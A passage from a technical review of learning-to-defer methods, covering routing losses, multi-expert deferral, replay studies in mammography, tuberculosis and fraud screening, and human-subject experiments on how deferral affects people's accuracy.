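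Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method for small problems. They write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve exactly, though slowly when there are many cases. They tested it on 1,000 noisy cases for which the best possible pair had an error rate of 7.5%. On new cases, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for their new loss and 21.4% for the softmax loss.

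### A fixed amount of human time

A deferral cost penalizes each case sent to the human, but many workplaces can instead have experts review only a fixed number of cases. In *Differentiable Learning under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Rodriguez cap the share of cases that the human may receive. The best router under a cap ranks cases by h − m, the human's advantage, and defers those with the largest advantage first until it reaches the cap or the advantage is no longer positive.

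If the human in the three-group example has time for only 50 cases, the router should defer 50 cases from group C, which gives an accuracy of 91.8%. If the human has time for 300, the router should still defer only the 100 cases in C. Filling the spare time with cases from group B would add 20 errors.

Okati and colleagues train the model in rounds, each time finding the training cases it handles better than the human and training it further on those. This sorting requires the right answers, which nobody has for a new case, so they then train a separate router to predict whether the model or the human will do worse. This method also failed on the simulated data with a perfect split.

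The exact program of Mozannar and colleagues can cap deferrals directly. It can also require equal error rates across demographic groups, which the deferral loss does not do by itself. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, a system had to classify tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other tweets. When they paired it with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and used error comparison to divide the work, the gap grew to 44.9 points.

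### Several experts

The optimal rule extends easily to several experts, such as the radiologists at a hospital. The router picks the expert most likely to be right about the case and defers to that person if they are at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding an expert can never make this ideal router worse, since it is never required to defer to them.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that real training can have the opposite result. The usual approach adds a "defer" output for each expert, and the loss rewards deferring to every expert who was right. If one expert is right 80% of the time, a class that is certain has an ideal share of 1/1.8, or 56%. With 20 such experts, its ideal share is 1/17, or 6%. The shares of all the classes shrink together, and the model struggles to tell the classes apart. The model underfits again, this time without any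 deferral cost.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on its own five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Increasing the number of experts from four to twenty raised the whole system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss.

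Their fix, PiCCE, considers only the experts who were right about a training case and rewards the one with the highest current score. With the softmax version, the error rate was 42.1% with four experts and 41.3% with twenty. They also used two datasets with answers from real annotators, MiceBone and Chaoyang. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the ordinary softmax loss and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, the error rate rose with both losses, but it rose less with PiCCE (from 1.2% to 2.0%) than with the ordinary loss (from 1.3% to 3.4%).

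In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object that PiCCE pushes down the scores of experts who were right but did not have the top score. An expert whose score starts slightly higher by chance is rewarded and moves further ahead, so a specialist in some rare type of case may never catch up.

One part of their network estimates the class probabilities, and a separate output for each expert estimates how likely that expert is to be right, so classes and experts no longer compete for shares. The router compares these estimates. In their tests, this was the only method that stayed stable as the number of experts grew and that beat the model alone on every real dataset. It resembles a hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues had used for a single expert, and it partly returns to comparing errors. The network again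 learns its class scores without regard to the experts, so a small model may lose some of the benefit of specialising.

Accuracy may not be enough to choose between these losses. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts and compared their loss with two earlier ones on photographs of house numbers, using two simulated experts and no deferral cost. All three systems were between 95.8% and 96.1% accurate, but the experts handled 21% of the cases under one of the earlier losses, 35% under the other and 73% under the new one. Setting a deferral cost or a cap on deferrals would at least have required someone to choose that share deliberately.

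### What the theorems assume

The guarantees in this section, like those for confidence thresholds, assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. They also depend on three things that are particular to deferral:

1. **The true answers are known.** They also have to come from someone other than the human whose accuracy the router is estimating. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the truth and the reading of another radiologist as the human's answer. If that radiologist's own readings served as the truth, she would appear to be perfect and the router would send her everything.

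2. **There are recorded human answers to the same cases.** These must include the kinds of cases that the machine will later keep, or the router can't tell who is better at them. Mozannar and Sontag tried to manage with fewer. They had human answers for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a model to predict where people go wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the human's record for another 50,000. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, against 95.1% for error comparison and 95.2% for the average annotator alone.

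3. **Routing does not affect the human's accuracy.** Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed function, and the later theorems do the same. A doctor is supposed to be equally accurate on a scan whether it arrives among 1,000 ordinary ones or among 100 that a machine found difficult. In the three-group example, the human's 95% accuracy in group C comes from a time when the human read everything. If it fell to 85% once the human received only group C, half of the gain from deferral would disappear, and below 75% the system would do better without the human. Whether people's accuracy does change in this way is a question for experiments.

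## Simulations on recorded human decisions

Most of the published gains from deferral were measured by replaying old decisions. Researchers collect cases that have known correct answers and that both a human and a model have already judged. They use a router to choose which cases to defer, take the human's recorded answer for those and the model's answer for the rest, and count the errors. Because nobody has to judge the cases again, researchers can compare many routers and thresholds on the same records.

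### Eye photographs

The study of eye photographs by Raghu and colleagues used recorded grades to simulate dividing the images between an algorithm and doctors. Dividing them lowered the error rate from about 4% for the algorithm alone to about 3.5%. Many doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had also discussed it and settled on a grade, which served as the right answer. When the router deferred a photograph, the simulation drew some of its recorded grades at random and took the majority view. It gave hard photographs extra readings by drawing more of their recorded grades. If the algorithm graded half the photographs and the doctors had time for as many readings as there were photographs in the full set, each remaining photograph got two grades.

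Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong on only about 5% of the photographs, so there were few that the router could usefully send to them. Raghu and colleagues also tested an ideal router, which sorted photographs by the actual error rates of the doctors and the algorithm instead of predicted ones. It did much better than the real router, and they suggest that improving the router may now help more than improving the diagnosis. A much simpler router, which used only the algorithm's own uncertainty, still beat both the doctors and the algorithm working alone, though by less than comparing error rates did.

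The simple router found a group of photographs, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, and error comparison found another such group, 44% of the total. A hospital that regards a machine's error as far worse than a doctor's might still automate groups like these. However, the test set was small, so the algorithm could still make occasional errors on such photographs.

### Breast and tuberculosis screening

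When Leibig and colleagues replayed German mammograms, they could not count cancers that both original readers had missed. For the main test of CoDoC, Dvijotham and colleagues used records with a longer follow-up. They had mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, and counted every cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months, 414 in total. The sensitivities are lower than in the German study, at least partly because some of these cancers were found long after the mammogram.

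| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

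The last row shows the strongest result. CoDoC caught slightly more cancers than ordinary double reading and reduced false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, a drop of about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Dvijotham and colleagues have weaker support for another claim, that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than two readers while using only 15% of that one reader's time. That setting had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for two readers, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The difference is within the five-point margin they use for calling one result no worse than another.

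The researchers repeated the test on American mammograms with a model from a different developer. Specificity rose from 84.5% for a single radiologist to 90.9%, sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, and the radiologist had about half as many examinations to read. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% means finding 29 out of 30, and one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three points.

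The tuberculosis records came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read each chest X-ray, and a laboratory test of sputum was used to determine the correct answer. All five systems did better than the radiologists overall, but deferring some X-rays to a radiologist still raised the specificity of three systems by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, with little change in sensitivity. Radiologists had to read one X-ray for every three or four people screened.

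Deferral did not help the two strongest systems. To test whether a better router might have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC two unfair advantages. They let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score, and they fitted it to the test cases themselves. It still barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before committing radiologists' time to deferred cases.

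CoDoC also sent more women over 70 to the human reader, although it had no information about age. The model's specificity for these women was much lower than the reader's. Deferral recovered much of the gap, but the combination did not beat the reader. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting "hypothetical" in its announcement of the work, since no clinic had used the system to make these decisions.

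### How much a learned router adds

Simple methods often perform nearly as well as elaborate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the plain threshold search that Leibig and colleagues had used. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there were plenty of past cases for tuning, as in the English and Bangladeshi data. CoDoC's smoothing helped only on the smaller American dataset.

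Mozannar and colleagues compared many of the published training methods on a wide range of datasets and released the data and software. Their own surrogate loss clearly beat its rivals on simulated data where a perfect split between model and human existed. On the wider benchmark, with more flexible models, they describe it only as competitive with earlier methods.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of comparisons. They score each method by its average accuracy over all levels of coverage, from humans deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. On chest X-rays that three people had labelled, the six methods scored between 87.3% and 91.5%. Their own method came first on all seven benchmarks, leading by 7.7 points on one benchmark with simulated experts and by 0.9 to 2.8 points on the other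 six. It can also combine a human's answer with the machine's, which a pure deferral system cannot do, so better routing may not account for all of its lead.

They also criticise the usual way of drawing such curves, which is to train a system once, sort all the test cases by deferral score, and move the threshold along the list. A working system can't do this, because it has to decide about today's cases before tomorrow's arrive. The curve also depends on how the system was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained their own method once for 20% coverage and once for 60%, and got two quite different curves. Reporting only the better curve overstates the method's performance.

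### Simulated experts

Replaying recorded decisions requires both the correct answer and a human answer for each case, and collecting them is expensive. Methods for several experts often need every expert's answer on every case. Few workplaces have such records, so many researchers simulate the experts as well.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated a bank's fraud team. The simulation used a million artificial account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the router divided these alerts among nine simulated analysts and a second model. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application. The router had only one analyst's decision per alert to learn from, as it would in a real bank.

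Each analyst also had a limited workload, which makes it unwise to route alerts one at a time. In an invented example, Ana and Ben can each take one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Giving the first alert to the better analyst, Ana, leaves the second to Ben, and the expected number of right answers is 1.55. Swapping them raises it to 1.80. DeCCaF, the system Alves and colleagues built, therefore estimates every analyst's chance of being right on every alert in a batch, then searches for the best overall allocation.

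Alves and colleagues measured the cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting an accepted fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. In the main scenario with fewer alerts, the cost was 4.79 when every application was rejected and 4.58 when the model made every decision. Dividing the alerts at random reduced the cost to 4.0, an earlier one-vs-all method to 3.63, and DeCCaF to 3.4. About half of DeCCaF's improvement over the model alone thus came simply from involving the analysts. Across six scenarios, they report an average reduction of 8.4%, apparently relative to the one-vs-all method.

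In one scenario, where false alarms carried a very small penalty, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The router's estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than guessing in that scenario. A bank could not assume that the method would work without testing it with the bank's own penalties for errors.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to reduce the number of human answers a router needs. Their model uses a small sample of an expert's past answers, as few as 20, to predict which other images that expert would label correctly. These predictions fill in the missing training records. The router can then adapt to a new expert from a similar sample. In tests on three image collections, its accuracy quickly approached that of a router trained on complete records as the samples grew.

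The ten experts in these tests were artificial. On the datasets with ten classes, each expert was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues explain that the system would rarely defer to much weaker experts, and would hardly need the machine if the experts were nearly perfect. They also deliberately used a small, fallible image classifier. Such a test can show that a router finds complementary strengths when they exist, but because the researchers built in those strengths, it can't show how far a hospital's own radiologists and software complement each other.

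### Experts who get tired

Real experts' ability may change as they work through cases, whereas simulated experts usually have the same ability throughout. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people in a photograph-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

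They built a router that accounts for this drift. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. The network receives each new image and a record of whether the expert's last checked answer was right, so the router can defer less as the expert tires. In the main test, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three of the real photograph labellers over 50 images.

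| Labeller | Ordinary deferral | With drift included | Same, without feedback on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The last column gives the accuracy when the router was never told whether the expert had been right. It is nearly as high as with feedback, so most of the gain came from the pattern over the 50 images that the router had learned in training, rather than from observing the expert. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern. For labeller 454, the gain from feedback reached 0.58 points during a temporary drop in accuracy.

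Mou and colleagues then replayed the labellers' real answers, 200 from each. Including drift raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The first two gains were statistically significant, but 200 answers were too few to tell whether the third was real. The researchers had apparently drawn the accuracy curves from these same answers. If so, the replay doesn't test whether a person tires in the same way on another day.

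The chest X-ray test used a drift pattern from a study of tired radiology trainees, exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with one pattern of fatigue and from 0.774 to 0.806 with another. In a third test, on abusive tweets with invented patterns of drift, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

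In every test with simulated experts, the expert's accuracy depended only on their place in the sequence, so difficult cases tired them no more than easy ones, and they got no rest when the machine kept a case. Mou and colleagues mention another 2026 method that ties accuracy to accumulated workload. They also note that a router that has almost stopped deferring gets no new answers from the expert, so it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Occasional extra deferrals could fix this.

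### What the records leave out

Replay, like the theorems, assumes that routing does not affect people's accuracy, but the recorded answers usually come from an ordinary mix of cases. The English radiologists read the mammograms of every woman who came for screening, about 1.6% of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. A radiologist who received only the deferred mammograms would probably see a higher share of cancers and far fewer clearly normal images. Old records can't show whether this would make her more or less accurate.

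Alves and colleagues warn that if the router gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her error rate rises, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that she has become worse at her job. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some alerts chosen at random, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh data for the router.

Records also include only the steps each case went through. This was not a problem when CoDoC deferred to the whole two-reader process, because the final decision was recorded. But if software replaces one of the two readers and disagrees with the other, the case may need an arbitration that never took place. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* warns that replacing the second reader may simply shift work to arbitration.

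### Cases on either side of the threshold

Once a router is in use, humans no longer judge the cases it sends to the machine, so the new records lack human decisions on those cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) works out what such records can still show about the effect of deferring.

If the model's answers to the deferred cases are available, researchers can calculate the effect of deferring by subtracting the model's accuracy on those cases from the human's. They usually report the gain in accuracy over all cases instead. In the earlier example with three groups, the router deferred 100 of 1,000 cases. The human was right on 95% of those cases and the model on 75%, so deferring raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on them but by only 2 points overall.

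Palomba and colleagues trained seven deferral systems on five datasets and examined the most accurate one for each dataset. When the router deferred the 10% of cases it rated most suitable, the human's advantage was 26.5 points for everyday photographs and 29.5 points for abusive tweets. When it deferred every case, the advantage was only 1.9 points on both datasets, so the routers had identified cases where a human was especially useful.

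On Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images, deferring lowered accuracy unless the machine kept at least 70% of the cases. When it kept 80% and 90%, the human seemed to have an advantage of 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. Deferral may therefore not have been useful, even though the system's accuracy rose slightly.

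For chest X-rays, deferring to a human raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points among male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. A gain that is not significant may still be real, especially in a small sample, so Palomba and colleagues go too far when they conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. The difference is still a good reason for a hospital to check the two groups separately.

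The problem is harder when the model's answers to deferred cases are missing, perhaps because a company won't release them to an auditor. For this situation, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, a method economists use to study policies with a cut-off. Suppose a router scores each case from 0 to 1 and defers those at 0.70 or above. A case at 0.69 should be much like a case at 0.71, but the machine decides the lower-scoring case and a human decides the other. If the machine is right on 80% of cases just below the threshold and the human is right on 86% of those just above it, deferring raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points for cases near the threshold. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

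The router should defer more cases if the human does better than the machine at the threshold, and fewer if the machine does better. The gap is zero at the most accurate threshold. If there is a deferral cost, the human should be ahead by that amount at the best threshold. On simulated data, the gap was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%. It was indistinguishable from zero between 40% and 50%, where overall accuracy also peaked.

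The same comparison works for a hospital that has introduced a machine into a process that humans used to run. It needs no second reading of the machine-decided cases and, unlike replay of older records, it uses the answers that people give to deferred cases in their actual jobs. But it covers only cases near the threshold. A cancer that the machine confidently clears has a score far from the threshold, so it does not enter the estimate. The method also needs many cases within that range. When Palomba and colleagues analysed the real datasets as if human answers to the machine-decided cases were unavailable, most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

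Both calculations also assume that routing one case does not affect the result of another. If a radiologist makes more mistakes after a long run of deferred scans, each deferral affects later scans, and the gap at the threshold no longer measures the full effect of moving the threshold. Palomba and colleagues leave the question of how deferral affects people's behaviour to future work.

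## Experiments with people who receive the deferred cases

Replays and theorems both assume that routing does not affect a person's accuracy. Routing could affect it by changing the mix of cases the person sees, and the person may also infer something from a deferral, such as that the case is difficult. Several teams have tested this with live participants, mostly members of the public who signed up online.

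### A pile of cases that are nearly all alike

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first examined which cases routers defer. They trained three routers on chest X-rays, only 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. One router used a confidence threshold, one compared errors as Raghu and colleagues do, and one used the surrogate loss of Mozannar and colleagues. When the routers deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 48.3%, 46% and 38.1%, respectively, of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. Random deferral would have included about 10% of them.

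A hospital may well want a doctor to see more of the sick patients, but this gives the doctor an unusual mix of cases. If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in the training data, they would make up 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays, four or five times their normal share.

The skew can be much stronger. Pesenti and colleagues also trained routers on galaxy photographs while making one class increasingly rare in the training data. That class's share of the deferred cases eventually rose to about 90% for two of the routers, up from about half. Its share reached 67% with error comparison.

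The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. They took the images from those that a router had deferred, after removing unclear ones. One group got an even mix, one got 90% smooth galaxies, and one got 90% that were not smooth. All three groups drew on the same two pools of images, and no one learned whether their answers were right.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy |
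|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% not smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other numbers in their rows.)

People did worse on whichever class was common. The odds of classifying a smooth galaxy correctly were 2.2 times as high in the balanced group as in the group that saw mostly smooth galaxies. People did better on the rare class, so a regression that separated the two classes found no significant effect of the mix by itself. But the common class made up 90% of the cases, and overall accuracy was nine or ten points lower than in the balanced group.

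This result is the opposite of the prevalence effect, which researchers have found in simulated airport screening and in mammography. People searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare, typically when it appears in 10% of images or fewer. That effect would have lowered accuracy on the rare class here.

Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect is a better explanation. A student who has answered "B" four times in a row on a multiple-choice test may doubt the next "B", because she expects the answers to be mixed. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people's answers moved towards an even split, which fits this explanation. The accuracies in the table imply that they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. They would have done so about 67% of the time if they had been as accurate as the balanced group on each class.

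A second piece of evidence is weaker. Pesenti and colleagues found that when participants in the skewed groups switched from one answer to the other, the switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This was not true in the balanced group. However, a long run in a skewed group usually consists of the common answer, so the switch is to the rare one. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, about 80% of "not smooth" answers were wrong, because so few of the galaxies were not smooth. The pattern could therefore appear even if participants paid no attention to runs. Pesenti and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and do not consider the matter settled.

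The two effects would have opposite results in a hospital. If most of the deferred scans are healthy, the test-taker's effect would lead to more false alarms and the prevalence effect to more missed disease. It is hard to guess which would be stronger among radiologists, who have learned over years how common a disease is. The galaxy participants had seen a dozen examples and could earn at most a £5 bonus for accuracy. One remedy that Pesenti and colleagues suggest, telling people that the deferred cases may be skewed, is easy enough to try anyway.

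### What to tell people about a deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Their router deferred the roughly 1% of photographs where the model was least sure whether an animal was present. They picked 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly, and showed them to 198 people. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

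Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. Showing the prediction made people less accurate on average (57.8%, against 60.2% without it). Photographs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the model too. When the prediction was right, many people would have given that answer anyway, and seeing only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were less sure of themselves and easier to mislead, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points.

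Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred. But participants didn't know that all 80 photographs had been deferred, so they may have assumed the ones without a note were easy and paid less attention to them. The 3.5-point difference is therefore not quite a comparison between working with a router and working without one. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test and also did better with the note, although the other messages affected them differently. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same messages to work best for other data or for people with other levels of expertise.

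The router had deferred photographs on which the model had low confidence, and people found them hard too, so their scores were low. In the project's records, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time, but mostly on photographs that were easy for everyone.

Error comparison can avoid this. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) used it to divide distorted photographs of everyday objects between a model and 196 people. Each person sorted 20 photographs into 16 categories. One group knew that the AI had passed the photographs on to them, a second got the same kind of photographs without being told, and a control group got photographs chosen at random.

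| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred photographs, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred photographs, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The model would have been right on only 60% of the photographs it deferred. Combining its answers with those of the group that knew about the deferral gave an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. (These figures imply that the model deferred about 17% of the photographs.)

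Hemmer and colleagues conclude that deferral made people more confident, which in turn made them more accurate and more satisfied. Comparing them with the control group is a poor test of this, because the control group had different photographs. The router had deferred photographs that people are good at, so easier work could explain all three improvements. It is fairer to compare the two groups that had deferred photographs. Between them, knowing about the deferral had an effect of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 3.5 points that Bondi and colleagues found.

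### Clinicians and a withheld prediction

The clearest evidence from professionals comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine American states and gave each nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, adapted from real patients. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three decisions per patient.

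Everyone decided three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for every condition. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was likely to mislead them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so this router was far better than a real one could be. The results cover only the conditions that it would have deferred:

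| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad scores returned unneeded treatments to their normal level but did not reduce missed ones. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the model deferred. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. A replay of the clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted neither change.

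One possible reason is that clinicians took the model's abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They had all ticked a box confirming that abstention did not mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind. Another possible reason is that the model still gave scores for the patient's other conditions, and these may have come to mind more easily. The second explanation would not apply to a router that hands over a whole case, such as a mammogram with no machine reading attached, because the radiologist would see no other scores.

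The cases without AI always came first, which is a weakness in the design. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the results, however, because it would have had to increase missed treatments without affecting unneeded ones. The clinicians also knew that their answers would not harm any patient, and they might be more careful on a ward.

Experience with similar tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance.

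### Who should hold the power to delegate

Instead of using a router, a hospital could let each doctor choose which cases to give to the machine. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared the two arrangements using 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. They randomly assigned 449 online workers to three groups.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
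|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to people | 87.0% |

Giving people the option to delegate raised their accuracy by 2.4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still did worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI that option raised accuracy by 15.4 points over people alone. This is 1.67 standard deviations, a very large effect for a behavioural experiment. Only 3 of the 146 person-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

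However, the workers in the last group classified all 100 photographs instead of receiving only the deferred ones. The researchers afterwards kept their answers only where the AI's score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. The 87.0% therefore comes from another replay, though it still shows that the AI chose better than people did.

People delegated badly mainly because they could not tell which photographs were too hard for them. They delegated more often as difficulty rose among the easier photographs, but delegation had no relation to difficulty among photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right. In a second experiment with 453 workers, Fügener and colleagues taught one group a good rule, which was to keep a photograph only if they were certain of the answer. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which was not significant. When the researchers enforced the rule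 by passing every uncertain case to the AI, the gain was 2.7 points (about 0.28 standard deviations), which was only just significant. People were not reluctant to use the AI, and they mostly followed the rule when they knew it, but their accuracy was only 87% even on the photographs they were certain about.

Teaching people where the machine fails may help more than giving them a general rule. In Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, online workers answered questions about written passages with help from an AI. First they practised on selected examples, saw how they and the AI had done on each, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. About half of those who had this training correctly worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, and their performance improved. (They may also have been the more able or attentive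 workers to begin with.)

Leaving the choice with people can make sense even if they choose less accurately. A doctor can notice that the machine has started making unusual errors, and the law may forbid a machine to make the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores a compromise for content moderation, in which people exercise control before the model goes into use instead of reacting to each output.

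### Automation, delegation and advice compared

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false and could search the web for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw this probability. The researchers measured people's accuracy at each probability level and used the results to predict which division of work would do best.

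They tested the predictions on about 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each of five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| Machine decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
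| People decide everything and see a probability at one of three levels | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |

(The times count machine-decided statements as zero.)

The best arrangement let the machine decide statements when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the rest along with the probability. It was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the machine alone, which scored 73.3%. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements between the machine and people. Showing people the probability added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

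Advice was much more useful when people had to decide everything, but they still did slightly worse than the AI because they overruled it too often when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this was mostly because people trusted their own evidence too much. Correcting that would add 1.7 points to their accuracy, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier study, radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight, so the best mix for professionals could be different.

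People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. In the second stage, when people decided every case, showing them the AI's probability reduced their reported use of outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0% of statements. This lowered the quality of their evidence only slightly. Deferral avoids some of this problem because people receive only the cases about which the AI is uncertain.

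This experiment also tested directly whether people's accuracy depends on which statements the router sends them. Agarwal and colleagues used the judgments of people who saw all kinds of statements to predict that the best arrangement would be 74.8% accurate, and it achieved 74.9%. People handled a little under half of the statements, so their accuracy on the deferred ones was apparently within a fraction of a point of the prediction, although a change of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Removing the statements the machine was confident about seems to have made little difference to how well people judged the others.

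This does not contradict the galaxy experiment. The deferred statements were a fairly even mix of true and false, and participants saw either a probability for each statement or the share that were true. They also found out after each answer whether they were right. The galaxy participants had a very uneven mix and none of this information.

How much people contribute also depends on the model. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its predicted advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. They did not run a new experiment, so the calculation assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

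### Tiredness and lost practice

People who receive only deferred cases lose the easy ones, which may have given them rest and practice. This seems to do little harm over the length of an experiment. Pesenti and colleagues compared accuracy on the first, second and third sets of 50 galaxies and found no significant change in any group. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people became faster after about 25 statements without becoming less accurate.

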